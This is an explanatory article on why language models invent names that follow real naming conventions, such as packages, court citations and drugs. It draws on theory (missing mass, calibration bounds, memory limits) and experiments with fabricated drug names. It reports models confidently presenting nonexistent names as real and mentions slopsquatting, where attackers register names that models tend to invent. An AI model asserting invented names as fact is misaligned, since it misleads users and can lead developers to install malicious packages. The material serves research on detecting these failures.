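# Convention-driven confabulation: why language models invent names that fit learned patterns

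## What it means for a model to invent a name

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes name a software package, scholarly paper or court case that does not exist. These names usually look real. A fake court case has two parties, a volume number and a page number, and a fake package has the kind of name a programmer might pick. *Convention-driven confabulation* means producing such a name because it fits a naming pattern that the model learned from real examples. Readers cannot tell from the form of the name that it is fake, and acting on it can cause harm. Lawyers have cited fake cases in court filings. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) note in *Refusing the Impossible* that an attacker can also register a package name that models tend to invent, and so get code onto the machine of any developer who installs it.

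### How a model writes a name

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a simplified example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

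The same loop produces names. Suppose a model is citing the US Supreme Court's school segregation decision and has written "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S." A number almost has to come next, because one nearly always follows "U.S." in citations. The loop doesn't consult a list of cases to find it. Because this case is so famous, the right page, 483, should still get most of the probability. For an obscure case, the model may have learned that a number belongs there but not which one. The probability then spreads over hundreds of numbers, any of which would complete a well-formed citation, and the software picks one anyway.

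The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A name can be fairly improbable as a whole even though each token in it was a reasonable choice. If a name has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the whole name has a probability of about 0.12. The early tokens also become context for the later ones, so once the model has written a made-up party name, it completes the citation around it.

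How adventurous the picking is depends on a setting called temperature, written τ. The network first gives each token a raw score $u_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the top token has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature (τ) of 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four tokens have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Always taking the top token ("greedy decoding") yields the same text from the same prompt. Neither a low temperature nor greedy decoding makes the likeliest completion true. If that completion is a package that nobody ever published, a low temperature makes the model give it more consistently.

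The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

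Post-training is everything that developers do afterwards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of answers of which a rater preferred one, and then on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. These stages can discourage invention, but they can also encourage it. In one preference pair from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the user asks what malaria is. The preferred answer cites a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. That preference is reasonable for malaria, but it would be bad if the model also learned to avoid admitting ignorance when asked about a package that does not exist.

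### Registries and naming conventions

Whether a name exists often has a definite answer because someone keeps a record, called a *registry*. A *naming convention* is a pattern in how a registry's entries look.

In software, the main registries are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) found nearly ten times as many packages on npm as on PyPI. An npm name can begin with a scope, which is an @ sign and an owner's name, followed by a slash and the package's own name. In an example from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how to collect code coverage from browser tests and named the package `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader`. The `@js-bits` scope is real and holds other packages, but not that one.

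Scholars cite a journal article by author, year, title, journal, volume and pages, as in Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (1948), *Bell System Technical Journal* 27, 379–423. Bibliographic databases are the registry of these articles. The convention for US court decisions is volume, reporter (a published series of decisions) and first page. For example, "347 U.S. 483" is the decision that starts on page 483 of volume 347 of the *United States Reports*, which anyone can look up.

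Many kinds of things have no registry, so researchers need another way to check whether a name exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) counted a term as nonexistent if it had no exact match, under several capitalisations, in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens. Its test names were made by joining a recurring pattern to a specific phrase. For example, joining "Methods in", a pattern common in conference names, to "Intelligent Human" gives the name of a nonexistent conference. Absence from a corpus is weaker evidence than absence from a registry, since a small festival may have left no trace on the web, but it is a reasonable substitute when there are billions of documents to search.

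### Four conditions

A name is a case of convention-driven confabulation when all of the following hold:

1. The name is well formed, meaning that it follows the naming convention for things of its kind.
2. No entry in the relevant registry matches it.
3. The model presents it as real.
4. The model would not have produced it without having learned the regularity.

An *invented name* needs only the missing entry and the presentation as real. The other two conditions say what sort of invention it is.

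Anyone can check a name's form, its absence from the registry and how the model presented it by looking at the output and the record, though each check involves some judgement. Whether the form is right depends on whose convention is applied. In *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B made up 31 identifiers while querying a synthetic factory database. Four of them imitated the database's own codes, such as BOND-VOID-002 where the real entry was BND-VOID-001. Another 18 were readable labels like "CNC-Bay-1" for a station that the database lists as "S1". Those labels fit the naming habits of factories in general but not of this one. The software accepted the identifiers as valid text, the queries matched nothing, and in 27 cases the model took the empty result to mean there was no data.

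When a model hedges, it is less clear whether it has presented a name as real. Dasu and colleagues count responses as hallucinations when they warn that a package may not exist and then write code that uses it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put hedged answers in a separate class of expressed uncertainty. The stricter rule seems right for code, because an install command works the same way with or without a warning above it. In prose, though, adding "I am not certain this paper exists" to a citation changes what the model has asserted.

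The causal condition concerns what the model *would have* done without the regularity, which no single output can show. Testing it requires varying the regularity while holding other things fixed, for instance by training models with and without it. A simpler design varies the names instead. Helmholtz HZI's *Understanding Fabrication* does this by grading 200 made-up bacterial strains from "Crimson Horizon" up to the properly Latinate "Luminaricella splendens". This measures whether a model will accept a conventional-looking name, not whether it would have invented one. Surveys of fake packages or fake cases therefore show that models invent names, but we can only infer that a convention drove the invention. That inference is fairly strong when the fake consists of familiar parts in their usual order.

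### Hard cases

A wrong fact about a real thing falls outside the definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and got three wrong dates. These errors don't count as invented names because Kalai is a real person and a date is not a name. For code, Dasu and colleagues propose testing whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary passes because the algorithm is real and only a detail needs repair, while a program that imports a nonexistent module fails because the import itself must be removed.

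Sometimes, though, the wrong fact is itself a name. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles with two other universities, and all three got both the title and the year wrong. Although the dissertation is real, these titles are invented names, because a reader who searches for a Kalai dissertation under any of them will find nothing. The test is whether the combination a reader would look up exists, so a reference can be fake even when its author and journal are both real.

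Whether a garbled version of a real name counts as invented depends on how people use the registry that lists the real one. If a citation drops a word from a title, a bibliographic search will usually still find the one work it could mean, so it makes sense to call that a citation error. A package installer needs the exact name, and a name that is one letter off either fails or fetches a different package, so a garbled package name is invented if no package has that spelling. (When the *user* makes the typo and the model supplies the correct name, Dasu and colleagues rightly count the answer as correct.) Measured rates of invention therefore depend partly on how loosely researchers match names.

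A model may name a package that has since been deleted from its registry. If it learned the name from old text, the name is outdated rather than invented, even though the install command fails in either case. A name should count as invented only if it had never existed up to the moment of the answer. This can be hard to check. *Importing Phantoms* reconstructs the contents of each registry at a given date from package names and release dates. Those dates show when a surviving package was added, but a package that its owner removed before the researchers collected the list would be missing from it and would look invented.

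Dasu and colleagues note that a false claim about a nonexistent module could later become true, and this does happen. The software developer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, records that ChatGPT kept sending people to the sheet-music service SoundSlice for a feature the service did not have, until the company built it. Registering a name later does not make the model's earlier answer right. This matters most when an attacker registers the name, because a researcher who checks the registry afterwards will find it there and count it as real.

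A model might tell a Python programmer to install a library from PyPI when it exists only on npm. The relevant registry is the one the instruction points to, so the name counts as invented. It is doubtful whether this case meets the causal condition, however, because the model may have recalled a real name and put it in the wrong registry without relying on any naming convention.

A *planted name* is a nonexistent name that the user or experimenter puts into the question. A prompt asking when a fictional festival first took place presupposes that the festival exists, and a model that answers with a date has accepted the name. Because the model did not produce the name, the causal condition cannot apply to it. Accepting a planted name is a failure to recognise that something is unknown, and should be counted separately from invented names. The details that the model adds may still be inventions.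 For example, Dasu and colleagues report a model that credited a nonexistent package to Microsoft.

The last case is a fake reference that already appears in an earlier paper. If a model repeats it, from memory or from a document retrieved by a search, the reference is an invented name in the sense that matters to the reader, because it looks real but refers to nothing. But the model would have produced it even without knowing how references usually look, so the fourth condition fails. Willison describes a well-known similar case, in which Google's AI summary reported a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that turned out to come from a fan-fiction wiki. Readers objected to his calling this a "hallucination", since the system had summarised its source as designed, and Willison accepted the objection.

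Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model copied a name or invented it, because most developers do not publish their training data. Open models make it possible to check. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B, whose developers pretrained it on Dolma, the same corpus used for the existence check. If such a model generates a name that never occurs in Dolma, it cannot have copied the whole name from its pretraining text.

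### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Most people call all of this hallucination, a word now used very loosely. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods and note that it differs fundamentally from what humans experience. Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy whom Willison quotes, complains that the word first meant things made up from nothing, then spread to any error or poor summary, and is now nearly worthless. Some data support his complaint. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

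"Confabulation" is a metaphor borrowed from psychiatry. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) cites a description of it as "honest lying," in which a patient believes a false memory, usually after brain damage. Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulation from the provoked kind, which a direct question draws out, and *The Character of Confabulation* applies that distinction to language models. Accepting a planted name looks much like the provoked kind. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers prefer the term to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model perceives anything, carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and suggests no intent to deceive. Many authors still use the two words interchangeably.

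Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal of Oxford, have added to the confusion by giving "confabulation" nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, reserved the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Two years later, Kim and colleagues tested models by asking the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, under varied instructions and five sampling settings. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if any version brings out the right answer, and a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt.

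The two senses are not exact opposites, as it happens. They agree about a model that gives a different wrong answer every time.

| Answers to a repeated question | Sense in the *Nature* paper | Sense in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Something else | Confabulation |

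Convention-driven confabulation can fall in any of these rows, because the four conditions concern where a name comes from and leave open how consistently it recurs. A model that spreads probability evenly over page numbers will give a new fake citation on each try. A model whose learned patterns all favour one plausible package name will give that name repeatedly. Slopsquatting depends on this repetition, since an attacker gains little from registering a name that comes up once. The *Nature* paper's detection method would miss repeated inventions because it measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. Farquhar, one of its authors, said in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. If a chatbot gives the same citation for a court case twice, the repetition reflects the model's probabilities and is little evidence that the case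 is in the reporter.

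## Why rules of form are learned better than facts of existence

A model can learn the form of a US Supreme Court citation from any example, but it can learn that *Brown v. Board of Education* starts on page 483 only from text that cites *Brown*. Package names and journal references work the same way. The model can learn the convention from thousands of examples, but the existence of each name is a separate fact that may appear in the training text many times, once or never.

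In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model of text as a mixture of syntax, which has a fixed set of rules, and knowledge, a growing stock of facts of which a few are common and most are rare. Their bound on a language model's avoidable prediction error has one term for syntax and one for knowledge. With N training sentences, the syntax term shrinks roughly as 1/N and the knowledge term only as 1/N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the tail of rare facts is heavier. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much text divides the syntax term by 100 but the knowledge term by only 10.

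Researchers also trained models of several sizes on synthetic biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Each model size had a frequency threshold, which was lower for larger models. Models gave wrong answers about people below the threshold, even those who had appeared many times in training. A naming convention recurs in every name that follows it, so models should learn it the way they learn syntax, while they should have the same trouble with an obscure package as with an obscure person.

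### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose a naming rule allows 1,000 names, of which 200 are real. The training text contains 500 mentions of these names, covering 150 of the real ones, and 50 of those 150 appear only once. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next mention in new text from the same source is of a name that did not appear in the training text. Nobody can count it directly because it depends on names that are absent from the training text.

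The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of names that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of mentions. To see why it works, take the 500 mentions, pick one at random and set it aside. Its name is missing from the other 499 only if it appeared once in the whole set, and the chance of picking such a mention is 50/500. The mention set aside is a stand-in for the next one, so the missing mass is about 10%. (A quarter of the real names are missing from the text, but they account for only a tenth of mentions because rarely used names are the likeliest to be missed.)

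A model might give 90% of its probability to the 150 names it has seen and spread the other 10% evenly over the 850 it has not. Only 50 of those 850 are real, so the model would invent a name in 10% × 800/850, or about 9.4%, of its mentions, even though it has learned the naming rule perfectly and never produces a name outside the 1,000.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions no training method can do much better than this. Their setting is generous to the model. The training text consists of independent samples from a fixed source, everything in it is true, and there are no misleading prompts. They make two substantive assumptions about the facts:

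- *Sparsity*: false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- *Regularity*: given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency in the source.

Kalai and Vempala also need the model to be calibrated. Calibration usually means that confidence matches the share of answers that are right, but they define it for generated text. In their sense, a model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the statements it generates with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in the source.

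This is a weak requirement, as the 1,000 names show:

| How the model distributes its probability | Calibrated? | Mentions that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on each of the 1,000 names | Yes | 80% |
| 90% on seen names, 10% evenly over unseen ones | Yes | 9.4% |
| True frequencies of all 200 real names | Yes | 0% |
| 100% on seen names | No, off by 10 points | 0% |

The third model would be ideal, but it would have to pick out the 50 real names among the 850 unseen ones. Because the names all follow the same pattern, nothing in the training text distinguishes the real ones from the rest.

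The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − η,

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}\;-\;\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)\;-\;\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here *g(H)* is the probability that the model generates a false statement, $\widehat{MF}$ is the Good-Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate, and Mis(*g*, *p*) is how far the model's distribution *g* is from being calibrated to the source *p*. The upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones is $e^{-s}$, and *n* is the number of training documents. The proof has two main steps. First, a calibrated model must put about as much probability on unseen statements as the source does, an amount called the missing mass. Second, regularity and sparsity imply that almost all of that probability is on false statements.

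The theorem guarantees nothing about the 1,000 names, because its bound is below zero. The ratio of the 200 real names to the 800 nonexistent ones is 1/4, which makes the third term at least 0.75. For 99% certainty (η = 0.01), that term falls below 10% only if there are more than 3,000 nonexistent names for each real one. The last term needs about 380,000 mentions to fall below one percentage point. The 9.4% comes from direct calculation, and the theorem extends the same reasoning to every calibrated model when the space of possible names is huge. Journal references easily meet that condition, because authors, titles and page numbers can combine in far more ways than anyone has published.

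The bound also can't be raised much. Kalai and Vempala show that the two-level model in the second row of the table is nearly calibrated with high probability, and its rate of falsehoods never exceeds the monofact rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared once (the monofact rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is how the rate of false records could stay below the monofact rate without violating the bound. A bigram model is a crude substitute for a chatbot, but it makes a relevant kind of error. It joins real actors to real films they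 never appeared in, much as a fake reference joins a real author to a real journal.

They then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut falsehoods by up to 40% in bigram models and fine-tuned transformers without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition shifts probability towards statements the model has seen, so one would expect this result from the theorem. The result also suggests that the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data can lead to more falsehoods.

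### From writing names to judging them

In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues gave a more general argument, which they expressed as an inequality. Someone who can write valid names and no invalid ones can in principle also tell the two apart, so if telling them apart is hard, writing only valid names must be hard too.

Divide all plausible outputs into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors, and pretraining produces a base model $\hat p$. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*. Now set it a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid outputs drawn from *p*, and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. To use the model as a judge, count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the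 share of items that this judge gets wrong, then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{iiv}\;-\;\frac{|V|}{|E|}\;-\;\delta$$

The factor of 2 is there because each kind of item makes up only half the test. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid outputs per possible error. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces outputs the judge would accept and how often the training source does.

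The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each such mistake adds at least that much to the model's error rate. If the judge rejects valid outputs that make up a share *m* of the source, the model must put at least *m* − δ of its probability on rejected outputs. Only a little of this can be on valid outputs, because there are |*V*| of them and each rejected one gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be on errors.

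In the 1,000-name example, the threshold is 1/800, or 0.125%. The two-level model gives each seen name 0.6% and each unseen name about 0.012%, so the judge accepts the seen names and rejects the others. Its only mistakes are the 50 real names that never appeared in the text. They make up 10% of the source and therefore 5% of the test. Doubling this gives 10%. δ is zero, but |*V*|/|*E*| is 200/800, or 25%, which is more than 10%, so the bound is again useless. If the rule allowed 100,000 names with the same 200 real ones, |*V*|/|*E*| would fall to 0.2%. The inequality would then guarantee at least 9.8% invented names, very close to the 10.0% the model would actually produce.

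In practice, δ should be small because pretraining tends to reduce it. If a model gives too little total probability to the outputs above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce its training loss. If the total is too high, scaling them down would do the same. Any model flexible enough to make these adjustments should learn them during pretraining. This is a good argument about base models, and it depends on the training objective rather than on the network's design or on writing one token at a time.

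The new argument also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. They prove that, with 99% probability, a base model's error rate is at least the singleton rate minus δ and two correction terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One of the correction terms shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows, from about 12 percentage points at a million examples to 1.5 points at a hundred million.

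### Models that abstain or look names up

Neither argument shows that every language model must invent names, despite the title of the 2023 paper. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a system isn't calibrated in the sense of the theorem, because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. The last row of the table shows a simple version, a model that names only what it has seen. It is off by 10 percentage points, equal to the missing mass, and it never mentions the 50 real names it hasn't seen.

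A base model has little reason to admit that it doesn't know something. Kalai and Vempala note that people seldom stop mid-statement to write that they have no idea, so a model that predicts text well will seldom do so either. Post-training can change that. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a loss of calibration in exchange for fewer hallucinations, though the plots measure confidence in an answer of A, B, C or D, which differs from the kind of calibration they study. Under the theorems, post-training can remove invented names but is not guaranteed to. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because most benchmarks reward guessing.

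Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that not every kind of miscalibration helps. They keep sparsity and regularity but drop calibration, and look only at the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most *K* statements are true and the model has not seen |*U*| statements, then any particular unseen statement is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|. If a model spreads its innovation rate over many unseen statements, most of that probability falls on false ones because there are so many of them. If it puts most of the probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false too. Miscalibration reliably helps only when it moves probability back to statements the model has seen.

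The experiments are less persuasive than the proofs. In small models trained on about 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But an output counted as a hallucination if a judge decided that it could not be a review, so the experiments tested whether outputs had the right form rather than whether they were true.

The theorems also don't apply to a model that can query the registry, because it no longer has to treat the 850 unseen names alike, as the regularity assumption requires. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text. Such a database would lack the same names as the text, so it wouldn't reduce the missing mass. It can help only if models also fail to retain names they have seen.

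More training data should also help as long as the set of real names stays fixed, because the missing mass shrinks as more of them appear. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They are responding to impossibility results from computability theory, which show only that a model must err on infinitely many inputs, and those inputs may be so rare that nobody ever types one. They set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem as concerning training data that differs from the real world. This is not quite right, since the theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same source, and its result depends on the training sample being finite. In practice, the sample may stay incomplete for a long time. In many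 natural collections with a few common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once hardly falls as the collection grows.

### Names the model has already seen

Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem does not explain invented references. A published article usually appears in several places, such as its authors' CVs, institutional web pages and competing indexes, so real articles should rarely occur exactly once in a large crawl of the web. The missing mass for references should therefore be small. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The same doubt about the theorem applies to popular packages and leading cases, but less to an unpublished district court order that nobody has cited.

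The frequency thresholds that Pan and colleagues found fit the capacity explanation, which Guo and Li (2026) formalize in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the model has seen every real name and may treat everything else as fake, so the missing mass is zero. The real names are a small random subset of a huge set of possible ones, and the model has a limited number of bits to remember them. It gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1, and the usual logarithmic loss penalizes it for being confident and wrong.

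Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory does best to give every real name the same high confidence, give most fake names zero, and give a fraction *q* of the fakes the same confidence as the real names. This uses memory better than forgetting some names or being a little unsure about all of them. It takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per real name. If a convention allows a million nonexistent names, then 10 bits per real name leaves about 1,000 fakes that the model cannot tell from real names, and 20 bits leaves about one. No confidence threshold can remove those fakes without also rejecting the real names. Programmers accept the same trade-off when they use a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes reports an item as present when it is not.

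Small transformers trained on about 15,000 random strings behaved roughly as predicted, and some unseen strings scored as high as the real ones. It is less certain that this result carries over to large models, whose billions of parameters might seem enough to store every package name. Guo and Li argue that the capacity available for such facts is much smaller, because grammar and reasoning reduce the training loss more than any list of arbitrary names does and so take up capacity first. If that is right, models learn conventions better than names even when the training text is complete.

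### How arbitrary is a name?

Both theorems on missing mass assume that unseen names are interchangeable, but some are more likely to be real than others. A package name is more likely to be real if its npm scope exists, and a reference is more likely to be real if its author works on the subject of its title. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by assuming only that an unseen statement may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. The correction term for sparsity then grows by a factor of *r*, so the guarantee weakens as the convention becomes more informative.

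In the example of the 1,000 names, suppose that some feature picks out 100 of the 850 unseen names, including 40 of the 50 that are real. If the missing real names are all equally common, a calibrated model will put 8% of its probability on those 100 names and 2% on the other 750. It will then invent a name in about 6.8% of mentions, compared with 9.4% without the feature. The names picked out are nearly seven times as likely to be real as the average unseen name, but the feature removes less than a third of the inventions because 60 of those 100 names are still fake.

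Guo and Li's second experiment supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, to recognise 10,000 items, using either random 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. ISBNs are far from random because their opening digits identify the publisher, and the fake ISBNs in the test followed the same statistics. Pretraining got the model to a good solution faster than training from scratch did, but the final trade-off between memory and error was the same for ISBNs as for random numbers. Knowing the convention lets a model reject malformed names but doesn't help it tell a real name from a fake that follows the convention equally well.

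### Why the same wrong name comes back

The theorems bound how often a model invents names but barely constrain which names it invents. In the worked example, each unseen name comes up once in about 8,500 mentions, so a user would hardly ever see the same invented name twice. That fits DeepSeek's three different answers about Kalai's birthday, but not invented package names, which recur often enough for attackers to register them.

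Das and Srivastava's argument shows that a very different model can have the same expected error rate. Suppose the model puts the whole 10% on a single unseen name. That name is fake with probability 800/850, so the model still invents a name in 9.4% of mentions on average, but always the same one. Such a model is badly calibrated, because it uses one name in a tenth of its mentions while the source hardly ever uses it. Missing mass and calibration alone therefore can't easily explain why a model often repeats one fake name, so something else must make the model prefer that name.

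Learned associations are a likely cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people and varied how strongly their surnames were tied to attributes such as birthplace. The stronger the tie, the less often models admitted ignorance about people they had never seen, even after training on examples that taught them to say "I don't know". Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. The team also asked commercial and open models, including GPT-5, each of a set of factual questions ten times. A model's answers agreed with each other more when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared together on Wikipedia, and the paper reports that this held even for wrong answers. A model could complete a package name from its first half in much the same way as it guesses a birthplace from a surname,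 although these experiments tested wrong facts rather than invented names.

Guo and Li's result suggests another cause. The fake names that a model confuses with real ones depend on its weights. These stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the same fakes should keep getting high scores. A low temperature magnifies differences in likelihood, so a fake that is only moderately more likely than the alternatives can come up nearly every time.

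## Experiments with made-up names that follow real naming rules

If models favour some fake names because of a convention, changing the form of a fake name should change how they respond to it. Researchers can test this by making up names that follow a convention to different degrees and asking models the same question about each. Because the researchers supply the names, these experiments test whether models accept fake names, not whether they invent them. They still come closer to isolating the convention as a cause than counting fake packages or citations does, because researchers can change the form of the name and keep everything else fixed.

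### Changing only the suffix of a drug name

Drug names suit this kind of experiment because they follow an official convention. The World Health Organization sets standard endings for generic names to mark a drug's class, so a name ending in "-cillin" should belong to a penicillin antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) took one real drug for each of 653 endings on an American Medical Association list and made two fake names for each drug. For ampicillin, the fakes are "dimicillin", which has an invented stem and the real suffix, and "dimiglimto", which has the same stem and an invented suffix of the same length. The team searched Google for each fake name and found none listed as a medication in the first ten results. If models respond differently to dimicillin and dimiglimto, the suffix must be the reason.

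Ten models did two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the question was "What is dimicillin?" and the options were the definition that fits the suffix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, the question was whether the drug is effective and appropriate for a condition that the matching real drug treats. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each answer treated the drug as real, and agreed with human labels in 92% of 300 cases.

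In both tasks, models accepted fakes with a real suffix more often than wholly invented words. In the multiple-choice task, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini picked the suffix's definition more often than 7-billion-parameter models did, presumably because they have learned more suffixes. In the open-ended task, two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, accepted the most fakes, and they often accepted the wholly invented words too. Asking models to reason before answering made them less likely to accept fakes but slightly more likely to reject real drugs. The suffix also affected how models interpreted everyday words. For example, they tended to treat "tablecillin" as a medicine.

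The open-ended task is better evidence of confabulation than the multiple-choice task. Drug suffixes are meant to indicate a drug's class, so a pharmacist who had never heard of dimicillin would guess that it was an antibiotic. A model that picks the penicillin definition may be making the same guess, although it did not choose the option "non-existent drug". But when a model discusses whether dimicillin works for an infection, it has treated dimicillin as a real product.

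Some suffixes have this effect more reliably than others. When Mo and colleagues attached each suffix to ten invented stems, the strongest effects often came from endings for drugs that inhibit a particular protein, such as PARP or EGFR. The team says that few suffixes have a consistent effect in the main text but describes such suffixes as widespread in an appendix, so it is unclear how many there are.

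### How much a model gets from the suffix of a real drug

The same swaps can show what a model relies on when it gets a real drug right. Mo and colleagues combined real and invented stems with real and invented suffixes, which gives four versions of each name. For each version they recorded *p*, the probability that the model gives to the right definition (or, in the open-ended task, to the answer "Yes"). Here are made-up values for two drugs:

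| Version of the name | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem, real suffix (RR) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Invented stem, real suffix (NR) | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Real stem, invented suffix (RN) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Invented stem, invented suffix (NN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total signal is what the model gains from the full real name over a wholly invented one, $p_{RR}-p_{NN}$, or 0.80 for both drugs. Three scores divide it up:

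$$\text{affix}=\frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}\qquad \text{stem}=\frac{p_{RN}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}\qquad \text{holistic}=\frac{p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

The holistic score is the part of the signal that appears only when the right stem and the right suffix occur together, and the three scores add up to 1. For drug A, the affix score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and the stem and holistic scores are 0.125 each. The model would do nearly as well on a fake name with the same suffix. For drug B, the affix and stem scores are about 0.06 each and the holistic score is about 0.88, so the model has learned this particular name.

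Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten sets of invented parts. They classed a drug as "no signal" if its total was not reliably above 0.1. Otherwise, they classed it by its highest score if that score led by at least 0.1. In the multiple-choice task, Qwen2.5-7B depended mainly on the suffix for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157, with no signal for 250. For OLMo-3-7B, the counts were 120, 115 and 384. The whole name mattered more in the open-ended task, where Qwen depended mainly on it for 187 drugs and on the suffix for 110. For OLMo, the counts were 172 and 80. This makes sense because the suffix gives the drug's class but may not show whether the drug treats a given condition.

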